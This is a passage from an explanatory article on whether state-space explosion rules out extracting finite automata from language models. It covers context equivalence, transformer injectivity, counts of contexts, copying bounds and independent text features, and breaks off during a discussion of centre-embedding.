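# State-space explosion as an objection to extracting automata from language models

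## What is state-space explosion in an automaton extracted from a language model?

State-space explosion is the rapid growth in the number of states a finite automaton needs as the system it describes becomes more complicated. A finite automaton is a list of states and rules for moving between them. Researchers who want to understand or check a neural network sometimes try to replace it with an automaton, and this often works for small artificial languages. For a language model that predicts ordinary text, a common objection is that the automaton would need far too many states to be useful.

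A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The tokens before the one being predicted form the context, and the context window is the largest number of them that the model can take into account. For each context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

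The objection concerns only this outward behaviour, so we can ignore the layers and weights inside the model. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) defines a language model as a function M that maps each string of tokens u to a probability distribution M(u) over the vocabulary plus a special end-of-text symbol.

### A three-state automaton

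The automaton that matches this definition most directly is the probabilistic deterministic automaton. It has four parts:

- a finite set Q of states;
- an initial state, which belongs to Q;
- a function π that gives each state a next-token distribution;
- a function τ that takes a state and a token and returns the next state.

"Deterministic" describes τ. The next token is random, but the current state and that token together determine the next state. To find the automaton's prediction after a context, we start in the initial state, apply τ once for each token, and look up π at the state we reach.

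Here is a small one, with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. State 1 is the initial state.

| State | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of end | State after a | State after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |

For the text "baa", the automaton starts in state 1, where b has probability 0.5 and leads back to state 1. The first a has probability 0.5 and leads to state 2. The second a also has probability 0.5 and leads to state 3, where the text ends with probability 0.8. Multiplying these four numbers gives the text a probability of 0.1. The automaton is in state 3 when the context ends in at least two a's, in state 2 when it ends in exactly one, and in state 1 otherwise. Nothing earlier in the context affects the prediction.

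Extraction starts with a trained model and produces a table like this one. It groups contexts that the model treats alike, makes each group a state, and records which state each further token leads to. For example, in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) ran networks over a text dataset, clustered the outputs, and counted how often each word led from one cluster to another.

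### When two contexts count as the same

Everything now depends on what "treats alike" means. Call two contexts u and u′ equivalent if the model gives the same next-token distribution after both of them, and goes on doing so whatever text follows:

u ≡ u′ if and only if M(uw) = M(u′w) for every string w.

The string w may be empty, so the definition covers the immediate prediction as well as all later ones.

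This relation adapts an older idea from the theory of formal languages, in which two beginnings of a string are equivalent if the same continuations turn both into strings in a given language. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) presents the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which states that a finite automaton for the language exists exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and that the smallest deterministic one has these classes as its states.

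Carrasco and colleagues prove the counterpart for distributions. Suppose that an automaton reproduces the model exactly and that two contexts lead it to the same state. The automaton then behaves identically after both, so the contexts must be equivalent. Inequivalent contexts therefore need different states, and the automaton has at least as many states as there are classes. This number is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as states. Appending the same token to two equivalent contexts produces two equivalent contexts, so the current class and the next token determine the next class. The smallest deterministic automaton that reproduces the model exactly thus has one state per class. The model's behaviour fixes this number, so no extraction method can produce a smaller deterministic automaton without some loss of accuracy.

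The three-state example shows why agreement on the next token alone is too weak a test. The empty context and the context "a" have the same next-token distribution, with 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for the end. But after one more a, the first context becomes "a", where the text cannot end, and the second becomes "aa", where it ends with probability 0.8. An extraction method that compares only current outputs, as the clustering of Wei and colleagues does, would merge states 1 and 2. The merged state could then record only how often an a led to a state where the text can end and how often it did not.

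The query-based algorithm of Carrasco and colleagues, an adaptation of Angluin's L\*, avoids this mistake. It keeps a table with contexts as rows and continuations as columns, and each cell holds the model's distribution after that context and continuation. On the toy model, it starts with the empty continuation as its only column. The contexts "", "a" and "b" have identical rows, so the first automaton it builds has a single state. Testing this automaton against the model produces the counterexample "aa". The algorithm adds that context and its prefixes as rows and finds that "" and "a" have matching rows but differ once an "a" follows each of them. It adds "a" as a column, which makes the three rows differ and gives the correct automaton. If the model has finitely many classes, the procedure always finishes. But each state it finds adds a row for every token in the vocabulary, which requires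 little computation with two tokens but a great deal with a real language model's vocabulary.

The continuation needed to distinguish two states can also be much longer than one token. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use cumulative Connect-4, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone has lined up four. A move is legal as long as its column has room, so the state of the game is the number of discs in each column. They give an example of two different boards that allow the same next moves. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to do so. When the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than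 99% of states. Their automata classify moves as legal or illegal, whereas a language model assigns probabilities, but in both cases a very good next-token score is compatible with losing the distinctions between nearly all the states.

Park and Choi (2026) apply the same definition to large language models in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*. They treat two inputs as one type when the model behaves the same way on both across a range of contexts, and they too point out that a shared output label is not enough. They require agreement only on the behaviour that matters for one chosen computation, which gives coarser classes than requiring every probability to match.

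Requiring identical distributions is a strict demand, because two contexts fall into different classes even if their distributions differ only in the ninth decimal place. The natural remedy is to merge contexts whose distributions are close, but closeness is not transitive. If probabilities count as close when they differ by at most 0.15, then 0.4 is close to 0.5 and 0.5 is close to 0.6, but 0.4 is not close to 0.6. A context with the middle value could join either neighbour, so the automaton depends on an arbitrary choice. Carrasco and colleagues avoid this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treating two distributions as equal if, for each token, both probabilities lie in the same interval. This restores the theorem of one state per class, but it can group distant probabilities and separate close ones. If the intervals are thirds, 0.34 and 0.66 count as equal, while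 0.33 and 0.34 do not.

### Where the term comes from

The term "state explosion" comes from model checking, an automatic technique for verifying hardware and software that has finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) uses the term for the exponential growth of the state space as the number of state variables increases. A system with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ possible states, because each new variable doubles the number of combinations.

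In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) notes that ten two-valued variables make 1,024 states, which a modern model checker handles easily. The fastest cache in one core of an Intel Core i7 processor holds 64 kibibytes, which by his count makes 2 to the power of 512,000 states, a number with more than 154,000 digits. He calls state explosion the number one problem in formal verification and says it is still unsolved, though the situation is much better than it was forty years earlier.

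Cumulative Connect-4 shows the same multiplication with counters in place of switches. Each column of a six-row board can hold from zero to six discs, so seven columns give 7⁷, or 823,543, states. With 1,000 rows, there are about 10²¹ states. The rules fit in a paragraph and seven numbers describe any position, but an explicit list of positions explodes because it needs a separate entry for every combination. The objection is to extracting a monolithic automaton, which is a single automaton that lists its states explicitly and is meant to cover all of a model's behaviour.

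### The objection and its three versions

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A deterministic automaton reproduces a model's next-token distributions only if it has a separate state for each class of equivalent contexts.
2. A language model's predictions for natural text depend on many features of the context that can vary independently of one another, and k independent yes/no features produce 2ᵏ classes.
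3. The number of classes is therefore too large for anyone to build, store or read an automaton that has a state for each.
4. So no monolithic automaton of usable size reproduces how a language model predicts natural text.

Premise 1 is a theorem, but premise 2 is an empirical claim about language and about trained models. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because if the features that matter are few, or nearly always occur together, the number of states doesn't multiply. The step to premise 3 needs actual numbers. The words "reproduces" and "usable" are also ambiguous, since people who raise the objection can mean at least three different things by them.

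The objection can be any of three claims. The exactness claim is that no finite automaton gives the model's distribution after every context. The feasibility claim is that no automaton small enough to construct and store comes within some stated error of the model, either on average over typical text or in the worst case. The readability claim is that no person could read an automaton that close to the model, even if one could be built.

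The exactness claim can be true of a model for which the feasibility claim is plainly false. Carrasco and colleagues construct an example of such a model, though for a different purpose. Its vocabulary is the single token a. After 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on a's, with the gaps always growing, the model gives the end of the text a probability of 0.6, and after any other number of a's it gives 0.4. Any two contexts whose lengths are on that list are at different distances from the next length on it, so some continuation separates them. The model therefore has infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton is exact. Yet a one-state automaton that always gives the end of the text a probability of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.1.

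A model with a finite context window can respond to only finitely many contexts, so an exact automaton for it exists in principle, even if it is too large to write down. Exactness is therefore the easiest of the three to settle and probably the least informative about real models.

An extracted automaton could be small enough for a computer to search and still be too large to explain anything to the person who asked for it. A model checker can easily handle 1,024 states, but that is already too many for a diagram. *Event-Driven Models* (2019), which describes a world by states and events, notes that adding ten yes/no variables to a model multiplies its states by 1,024, and that a chart of a graph that size would be "immensely complicated".

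Which version matters depends on what the automaton is for. Someone who wants to interpret a model needs readable states, so that they can look at a state and say what it stands for, as one can with the three states above. Someone who wants to verify a model hopes to show that it never produces a certain kind of output, by searching the automaton's states with established model-checking tools. They can use an automaton with a million unreadable states, but they need a bound on the worst-case error, because the model may produce the forbidden output in the one context where it and the automaton disagree. Wei and colleagues give both purposes as reasons for extraction. They report that exact learning algorithms had done well on networks trained on formal languages, but that the computation required limited their use on natural language. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal,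 Faizi and colleagues (2026) see this barrier as the reason "automata-based verification of practical language models has remained elusive". Their own conversion method requires computation that grows exponentially with the length of text it covers.

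## How many contexts can a language model tell apart?

In principle, an exact automaton exists for any language model with a bounded context window, which seems to defeat the state-explosion objection. If the window holds K tokens, the automaton's state is the last K tokens. The next-token distribution depends only on this state. Each new token also determines the next state, because the program that runs the model appends the token and drops the oldest one.

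*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) works out this construction. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a vocabulary of T tokens, the paper's chain has one state for every sequence of one to K tokens, for a total of T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. Only the choice of the next token is random, and that token determines the next state, as in a probabilistic deterministic automaton. Each step adds a token to the sequence. Once the sequence fills the K-token window, each step also drops the oldest token, so the chain never returns to shorter sequences.

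They built this chain for a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. They trained a small network on a string of 40 digits in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. Then they ran the network on all 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts and recorded the probabilities in a table with 14 rows and 14 columns.

The smallest exact automaton may need fewer states than this, because equivalent contexts share one. How many it needs depends on the rule the network follows. Under the even-or-odd rule, none of the eight full windows merge:

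- If two windows differ in the newest digit, appending two 0s leaves that digit as the only difference, and the predictions then differ.
- If they agree on the newest digit but differ in the middle one, appending a single 0 has the same effect.
- If they differ only in the oldest digit, the predictions differ already.

But if the next digit depended only on the most recent one, two states would be enough to represent all eight windows. The number of contexts is therefore only an upper bound on the number of states needed.

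### Counting every context

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024. If the window held one token, there would be 50,257 contexts. With two tokens there would be about 2.5 billion, and with three about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so a complete list quickly becomes impractical. With the full window there are 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Including shorter contexts raises the total by about one part in 50,000.

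Window length affects the number of contexts much more than vocabulary size does, because the window length is the exponent. Doubling GPT-2's vocabulary would add 308 digits to the count, while doubling its window would square the count and add more than 4,800. Windows have also grown far more than vocabularies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a million-token window. Assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama-3.1's, that window allows about 10 to the power of 5.1 million contexts.

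Almost all of these contexts are gibberish, since 1,024 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary look nothing like text. Someone who needs a worst-case guarantee still has to account for them, because a user can type anything. But someone who wants an automaton that is accurate on average over ordinary text can ignore them, so it is fairer to extraction to count only plausible contexts.

### Counting plausible text

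Information theory gives an estimate of the number of typical texts of a given length. Suppose that text carries h bits per token on average, so each token is as hard to predict as a fair choice among 2ʰ options. A typical text of n tokens then has a probability of about 2⁻ʰⁿ. Since the probabilities of all typical texts add up to nearly 1, there are about 2ʰⁿ of them.

If h is 4 bits per token, equivalent to a fair choice among 16 tokens, a window of 1,024 tokens has about 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 10¹²³³, typical contexts. Restricting the count to plausible text excludes all but one in 10³⁵⁸¹ possible contexts, but still leaves far too many to list. Even if h were 1 bit per token, making each token as predictable as a coin toss, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ typical contexts.

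| Model | Vocabulary | Window | All full-length contexts, as a power of ten | Typical contexts at 4 bits per token, as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1,024 | 4,814 | 1,233 |
| GPT-3 | 50,257 | 2,048 | 9,628 | 2,466 |
| Million-token window, assumed vocabulary | 128,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.1 million | 1.2 million |

No collection of text covers more than a tiny part of these lists. Zekri and colleagues compare GPT-3's chain, which has about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves with non-zero probability, with its training data, which had 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. A dataset of that size contains at most 5 × 10¹¹ different contexts, so nearly every long context the model receives in use is new to it. Extracting an automaton by running a model over a dataset likewise covers only a minute fraction of the possible contexts, and it needs some rule for assigning all the others to states.

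The automaton whose states are the last K tokens refutes the claim that no automaton can match the model exactly. It doesn't refute the claim that extracting one is infeasible, because it is too large to store. An extracted automaton could be small only if an enormous number of K-token contexts were equivalent.

### Do any contexts merge?

A theorem about transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, bears directly on this question. A transformer computes a vector of numbers for each token position in each layer, and it obtains the next-token distribution from the last layer's vector at the last position. Many of its operations can send different inputs to the same output, so one might expect different contexts to produce the same final vector quite often.

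*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, two different contexts almost never produce the same last vector. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and context window, whose starting weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. After any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, any two different contexts within the window have different last vectors with probability one. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.

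The proof relies on the network's components being real-analytic, which roughly means smooth enough for a power series to describe them around every point. It has four steps.

1. Fix two different contexts and consider the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve in the plane has no area.
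2. To rule out the first case, find one choice of weights that separates the two contexts. If they differ in the last token, let the last vector simply record that token and its position. If they differ earlier, let the network copy information from the first position where they disagree.
3. There are finitely many pairs of contexts, so the weights that cause a collision for at least one pair still form a set with no volume. Random starting weights avoid such a set with probability one.
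4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any, except on a negligible set of weights. Training therefore does not move the weights into the collision set either.

Someone can still construct collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same input vector, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing. But random starting weights followed by ordinary training produce a collision with probability zero.

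The theorem is about vectors, but the definition of equivalent contexts is about distributions, so we also need to show that different vectors give different distributions. The model turns the last vector into one score per token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Two vectors give the same distribution only if their logits differ by the same constant for every token. GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a vector of 768 numbers, so equal distributions would place 50,256 linear conditions on the 768 coordinates of the difference between two vectors. For almost any output matrix, only a difference of zero satisfies them all, so different vectors give different distributions. There is also practical evidence that the distribution retains a lot of information about the context. Nikolaou and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained separate networks to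 reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities, though only approximately.

In exact arithmetic, no two contexts within the window are equivalent, because each gives a different next-token distribution. The smallest exact deterministic automaton for such a model therefore needs a separate state for every context, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states for GPT-2.

The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which assigns probabilities with no regard to grammar or meaning. Such a network has just as many classes as a trained one with the same vocabulary and window. The exact count is therefore not a discovery about language, and it doesn't show whether the distinctions a trained model makes are useful for prediction. Someone who believes in small automata can reasonably reply that most of those distinctions are noise.

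### What the collision tests show

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the prompts' last vectors across all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B.

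If the vectors fell into a billion equally common groups, we would expect about five collisions among 5 billion random pairs, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. The first test is therefore good evidence that the vectors form more than a billion groups on ordinary text. A billion states is already far too many for a person to read, but it is much smaller than 10¹²³³. No experiment of this kind could get close to that number, so the case for it rests on the theorem.

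A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), extends the theorem to smooth training methods beyond plain gradient descent, including the widely used Adam. Von Strauss notes that the proof treats weights as real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision, and that it does not cover common practices such as clipping large updates. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model that the real one only approximates.

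### Differences too small to matter

Two vectors can be distinct but so close that the difference has no practical effect. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that this happens for certain sequences. They compare a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last vectors of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. This is compatible with injectivity, since the distance can approach zero without reaching it.

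Researchers asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. At a length of around 50, the difference between the model's vectors for the two strings was close to the smallest that the computer's arithmetic could represent. With varied digits, the vectors stayed distinct at longer lengths, though the difference still tended to shrink as the strings grew. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

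These results do not contradict the collision tests, because the inputs are very different. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled mostly ordinary text and code, where contexts differ in many places, while Barbero and colleagues chose highly repetitive strings that differ as little as possible. The vectors of two ordinary documents are easy to distinguish, but an automaton must also handle two nearly identical contexts. Von Strauss provides some evidence on such pairs by dividing the distance between two last vectors by the number of tokens in which the contexts differed, then looking at the pairs with the smallest ratios. In Llama-3 and Qwen models, these ratios tended to fall as contexts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models.

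Rounding can make slightly different vectors identical. Von Strauss rounded the vectors' coordinates to coarser values and counted these collisions. At the models' normal 16-bit precision and at 8 bits, there were none among his prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He explains this with a bound on how far rounding can move a vector. Rounding to a grid with spacing δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector of d coordinates by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors stay distinct if each moves by less than half the distance between them. For this model, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so no collisions can occur while the grid spacing is less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between vectors.

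Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the network's weights rather than its vectors. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network, which still computes its vectors at higher precision and can give different inputs different vectors. Rounding the vectors after the network has computed them erases differences between them.

Even a distance between contexts that remains after rounding may have little effect on prediction. Injectivity does not determine how many states remain after merging contexts within a tolerance.

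### How many contexts can the vectors label?

Finite precision also limits how many different last vectors there can be. GPT-2 Small's vector has 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, it takes up 24,576 bits and can have at most 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ values, which is enough to give each of the model's about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² contexts its own. At 16 bits per number, there are only 2¹²²⁸⁸ values, so many contexts must share one. That is still more than enough for each of the roughly 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ typical contexts to have its own.

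The last vector is too small to distinguish every context that fits in a long window. Llama-3.1-8B's vector of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. Identifying a token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the vector cannot have a different value for every context once contexts exceed about 3,860 tokens. If we count only typical text, at 4 bits per token, the limit rises to 16,384 tokens. Distinguishing every context in a million-token window would take about 17 million bits, or more than a million 16-bit numbers. On an actual computer, then, some long contexts must have identical last vectors, despite the theorem's guarantee for real numbers.

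Two contexts can have the same last vector without being equivalent. Equivalent contexts give the same predictions after every continuation, and a transformer's later predictions depend on more than the last vector. At each layer, the transformer also computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. To process a new token, it uses attention, which compares the token with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the stored values. Two contexts with the same last vector but different caches can therefore give different predictions one token later.

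The cache has far more room than it needs to identify each token. In each of its 12 layers, GPT-2 Small stores a key of 768 numbers and a value of 768 numbers, which makes 18,432 numbers per token. At 32 bits each, that is nearly 590,000 bits, while 16 bits are enough to identify a token. Because the cache grows with the text, it doesn't run out of room as the context window gets longer.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that reconstructs a context from left to right, using a model's internal vectors at all positions of one layer. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average for prompts of 20 tokens. They leave open how to recover a context efficiently from the last vector alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the vectors at all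 positions.

Newer models use smaller caches. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a design that compresses the keys and values of several tokens into a single entry and then lets each new token use only the highest-scoring entries. The design in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares cache entries across layers and stores the main cache at 4 bits per number. Such compression could in principle force different contexts to produce the same cache, but only if it were extreme. A single entry standing for 100 tokens would need about 1,700 bits to identify them all, and 425 four-bit numbers provide that much. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover these designs as it stands, because its proof requires smooth operations, and choosing the highest-scoring entries and rounding to 4 bits both involve sudden jumps. It is an open question whether every context remains distinct in these models.

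### Memory that grows with the text

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) gives a precise way to compare a single vector with a growing cache. It defines a network's state complexity as the number of different configurations its internal state can reach on inputs of length n. To make this number easier to analyse, Merrill lets the weights grow towards infinity, so that each unit settles on a few discrete values and small numerical differences disappear. A network's state complexity cannot exceed the number of possible inputs of length n, which is Tⁿ for a vocabulary of T tokens.

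Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before transformers, read one token at a time and update a fixed-length vector. The number of configurations they reach depends on the update rule.

- In a simple recurrent network, every unit ends up at −1 or 1, so k units have at most 2ᵏ configurations, however long the text is.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is also limited to a constant number, because each unit can only take the values −1, 0 and 1.
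- In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each unit can work as a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. It has at most 2n + 1 values after n steps, so the total grows as nᵏ.
- A network with attention keeps a separate vector for every token, and its full state can reach a number of configurations that grows exponentially with n.

Merrill shows that the weighted average attention computes from all those vectors can take far fewer values, at most on the order of n². The exponential number therefore applies to the stored list, not to the summary of it that goes into any one prediction. This is compatible with the theorem that every context has its own last vector, because the two results count different things. In exact arithmetic, two averages that differ in the twentieth decimal place are different vectors, while Merrill's limit removes most distinctions that fine.

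Even a network with a constant number of configurations, which is finite-state in theory, can have far more states than anyone could list. By Merrill's formula, a simple recurrent network with 1,000 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰¹, and an LSTM of the same size can have up to about 10³³¹¹ after 1,024 tokens. When researchers extract small automata from recurrent networks trained on artificial languages, the automata are small because the task needs few states and most configurations turn out to be equivalent or never occur, not because the networks lack capacity.

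Merrill also tested whether trained networks obey these limits. He trained two-unit networks on strings of up to 1,000 a's, the same number of b's and a final c, then tested them on strings with 2,000 to 2,200 a's. Predicting the c requires counting, which a network with a constant number of states cannot do for arbitrarily long strings. Yet the simple network and the GRU did it almost perfectly. He then trained and tested the networks with a little random noise added to their state at every step. The simple network's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.9% and the GRU's from 99.9% to 53.9%, because they had been counting with differences in state too small to survive the noise. The LSTM's accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

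## Which features of sentences and texts multiply the states?

A transformer's exact predictions distinguish all contexts, but many of the differences could be too small to matter. One way to show that language itself requires many states is to find a set of contexts where, for any two, some continuation can be added to both after which clearly different tokens should come next. No two contexts in the set can then share a state, so an automaton needs at least as many states as the set has contexts.

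### Repeating a passage word for word

Suppose that a text contains a passage of n tokens and later repeats it after a cue, such as "she read it out again:". An automaton that gives the correct token more than half the probability throughout the repetition needs a separate state for every possible passage. If two different passages led to the same state, the automaton would give the same distribution for the next token after the cue and any opening tokens that the passages share. But the correct next token at that point is different for each passage, and no distribution can give two different tokens a probability of more than one half each.

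Twenty arbitrary tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form 50,257²⁰ passages, so an automaton needs about 10⁹⁴ states to distinguish them. Plausible text with 4 bits of entropy per token has about 2⁸⁰ typical passages of this length, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. Listing one state for each, at one byte per state, would take about a trillion terabytes. Merging contexts with similar predictions doesn't help, because the predictions that distinguish these contexts differ greatly.

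Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a version of this bound for the average error. Their generalised state space model is a deterministic automaton with a finite set S of states, except that it outputs a single token instead of a distribution. The model reads L tokens picked at random from an alphabet of D, followed by a copy symbol, and has to output the same L tokens. Its state when the copy symbol arrives determines the whole output, so it can copy at most |S| of the Dᴸ possible strings and fails with a probability of at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. Drawing the output at random would not lower this minimum, because the probabilities of the strings each state can produce add up to at most 1.

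An automaton with a billion states can repeat any string of six lower-case letters, since there are only about 309 million of them. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, so it could repeat at most one in eight. It could repeat fewer than one in 10¹⁹ strings of 20 letters.

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies random strings almost without error and whose vectors need to grow only logarithmically with the string's length. At each step, the transformer finds where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the context and outputs the token that followed them there. It can go wrong only if the string contains the same short sequence twice. The procedure is simple because the transformer's cache stores the string itself.

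Transformers that learned to copy from examples seem to use this kind of lookup. Their accuracy dropped on test strings with planted duplicate sequences of five or more letters, as expected if they find their place by matching about five letters.

The researchers then took language models already trained on ordinary text and compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models, which update a fixed-length vector as they read. They gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries in the book, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, was more accurate than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The transformers were also much better at copying passages of web text. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model failed on every string of length 300.

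The larger Mamba models' vectors had enough bits to hold the text, so the theorem alone doesn't explain these failures. The models had not learned to use those bits for exact recall. Yet they were generally slightly better than transformers of similar size at predicting their training text. This suggests that exact recall contributes little to average accuracy, even though it requires an enormous number of states. An automaton that can't repeat passages might therefore be acceptable to someone who wants good average accuracy, but not to someone who needs a worst-case guarantee.

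The number of states also depends on the order in which information appears. In another task of Jelassi and colleagues, the model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what came after it. When the short sequence followed the string, the fixed-memory models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they succeeded at every length tested, because they only had to store the short sequence and detect a match. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in hybrid networks, which mix attention layers with fixed-memory layers. If an attention layer looks up the answer straight after the question, the fixed-memory layer has to carry only the answer through the rest of the text. An automaton needs separate states for the possible passages until the question arrives. After that,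 passages with the same answer can likewise share a state, provided that no other question about the passage can follow.

Later work extends the limit to other forms of recall. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves that a model whose memory and computation per token do not grow with the text can recall only a bounded number of key–value pairs, such as names with phone numbers. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which the answers to some set of possible questions would together determine the passage. For these tasks, a network with only fixed-memory layers needs either more layers as the passage gets longer or a layer whose number of states grows exponentially with the passage's length.

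In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested where trained hybrids keep such information. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then kept either the attention cache or the fixed-size state and reset the other. With only the cache, the models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at finding a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list, but with only the fixed-size state, their accuracy fell to zero, even for very short lists. The reset itself could have caused some of the drop, since the two memories normally change together.

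### Features that vary independently

Most text never repeats a long passage, but all text has properties that persist for a while and affect later words. A story might have these four:

- A quotation is open or not, which determines whether a closing quotation mark can come next.
- The narration is in the past or the present tense, which affects the next verb of narration.
- The spelling is British or American, which determines whether "painted in the same" leads to "colour" or "color".
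- A character called Alex is a man or a woman, which determines whether "Alex hurt" leads to "himself" or "herself".

All 16 combinations can occur, and each requires its own state. More generally, suppose there are k yes/no features, and each has a continuation after which the correct prediction depends on that feature, whatever the values of the others. Two contexts with different combinations differ in at least one feature, so the continuation for that feature leads to different correct predictions, and the contexts need separate states. If every combination can occur, the automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states, which is about 1.1 × 10¹² for 40 features.

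Features with more than two values multiply the states faster. Suppose a novel has 20 characters, each in one of five rooms. There are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible arrangements, and the text can continue with a sentence that gives any character's location. Each arrangement therefore needs its own state, as does each position in cumulative Connect-4.

Afendulev and colleagues provide some evidence that trained models can combine such features freely. They prepared two contexts with different small dictionaries and different instructions about which language to answer in. They then combined the attention cache from the first context with the fixed-size state from the second and asked for a value from the dictionary. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first context in the language required by the second. This experiment covers only two features in two hybrid models,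 and the figure of 40 above is an illustration, not a measurement. But a long document probably has more than a few features that matter later and can vary separately.

The strongest reason for doubt is that real features are often related. If British spelling always came with prices in pounds, recording the currency as well would add no states. Some values of a feature can also be much rarer than others. Suppose each of 40 independent features has its unusual value in only 10% of contexts. About 4.6 million combinations have at most six unusual values, and these cover 90% of contexts. An automaton with one state for each of these combinations would be large but easy to store, though it would lack states for nearly all of the 10¹² possible combinations. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires counting the full product, but the number of states needed for average accuracy depends on how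 common the combinations are.

In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs*, Cooper and colleagues prove that a stack of fixed-memory layers behaves like a single layer whose number of states is at most the product of the individual layers' state counts. Forty layers with two states each could therefore behave like one automaton with up to 2⁴⁰ states, which is why storing features separately takes much less memory than listing their combinations.

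### Nesting without a limit

The best-known argument against finite automata for language is about grammar. In formal English, "if" pairs with "then" and "either" pairs with "or", and one pair can sit inside another, as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk." Linguists call this centre-embedding, because the inner clause interrupts the outer one.

In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, Chomsky (1956) concluded that no finite-state process that produces a sentence symbol by symbol can serve as a grammar of English. Levinson (2013) explains that Chomsky's 1957 version of the argument compares English constructions such as the conditional with a mirror language, in which the second half of each string is the first half reversed.

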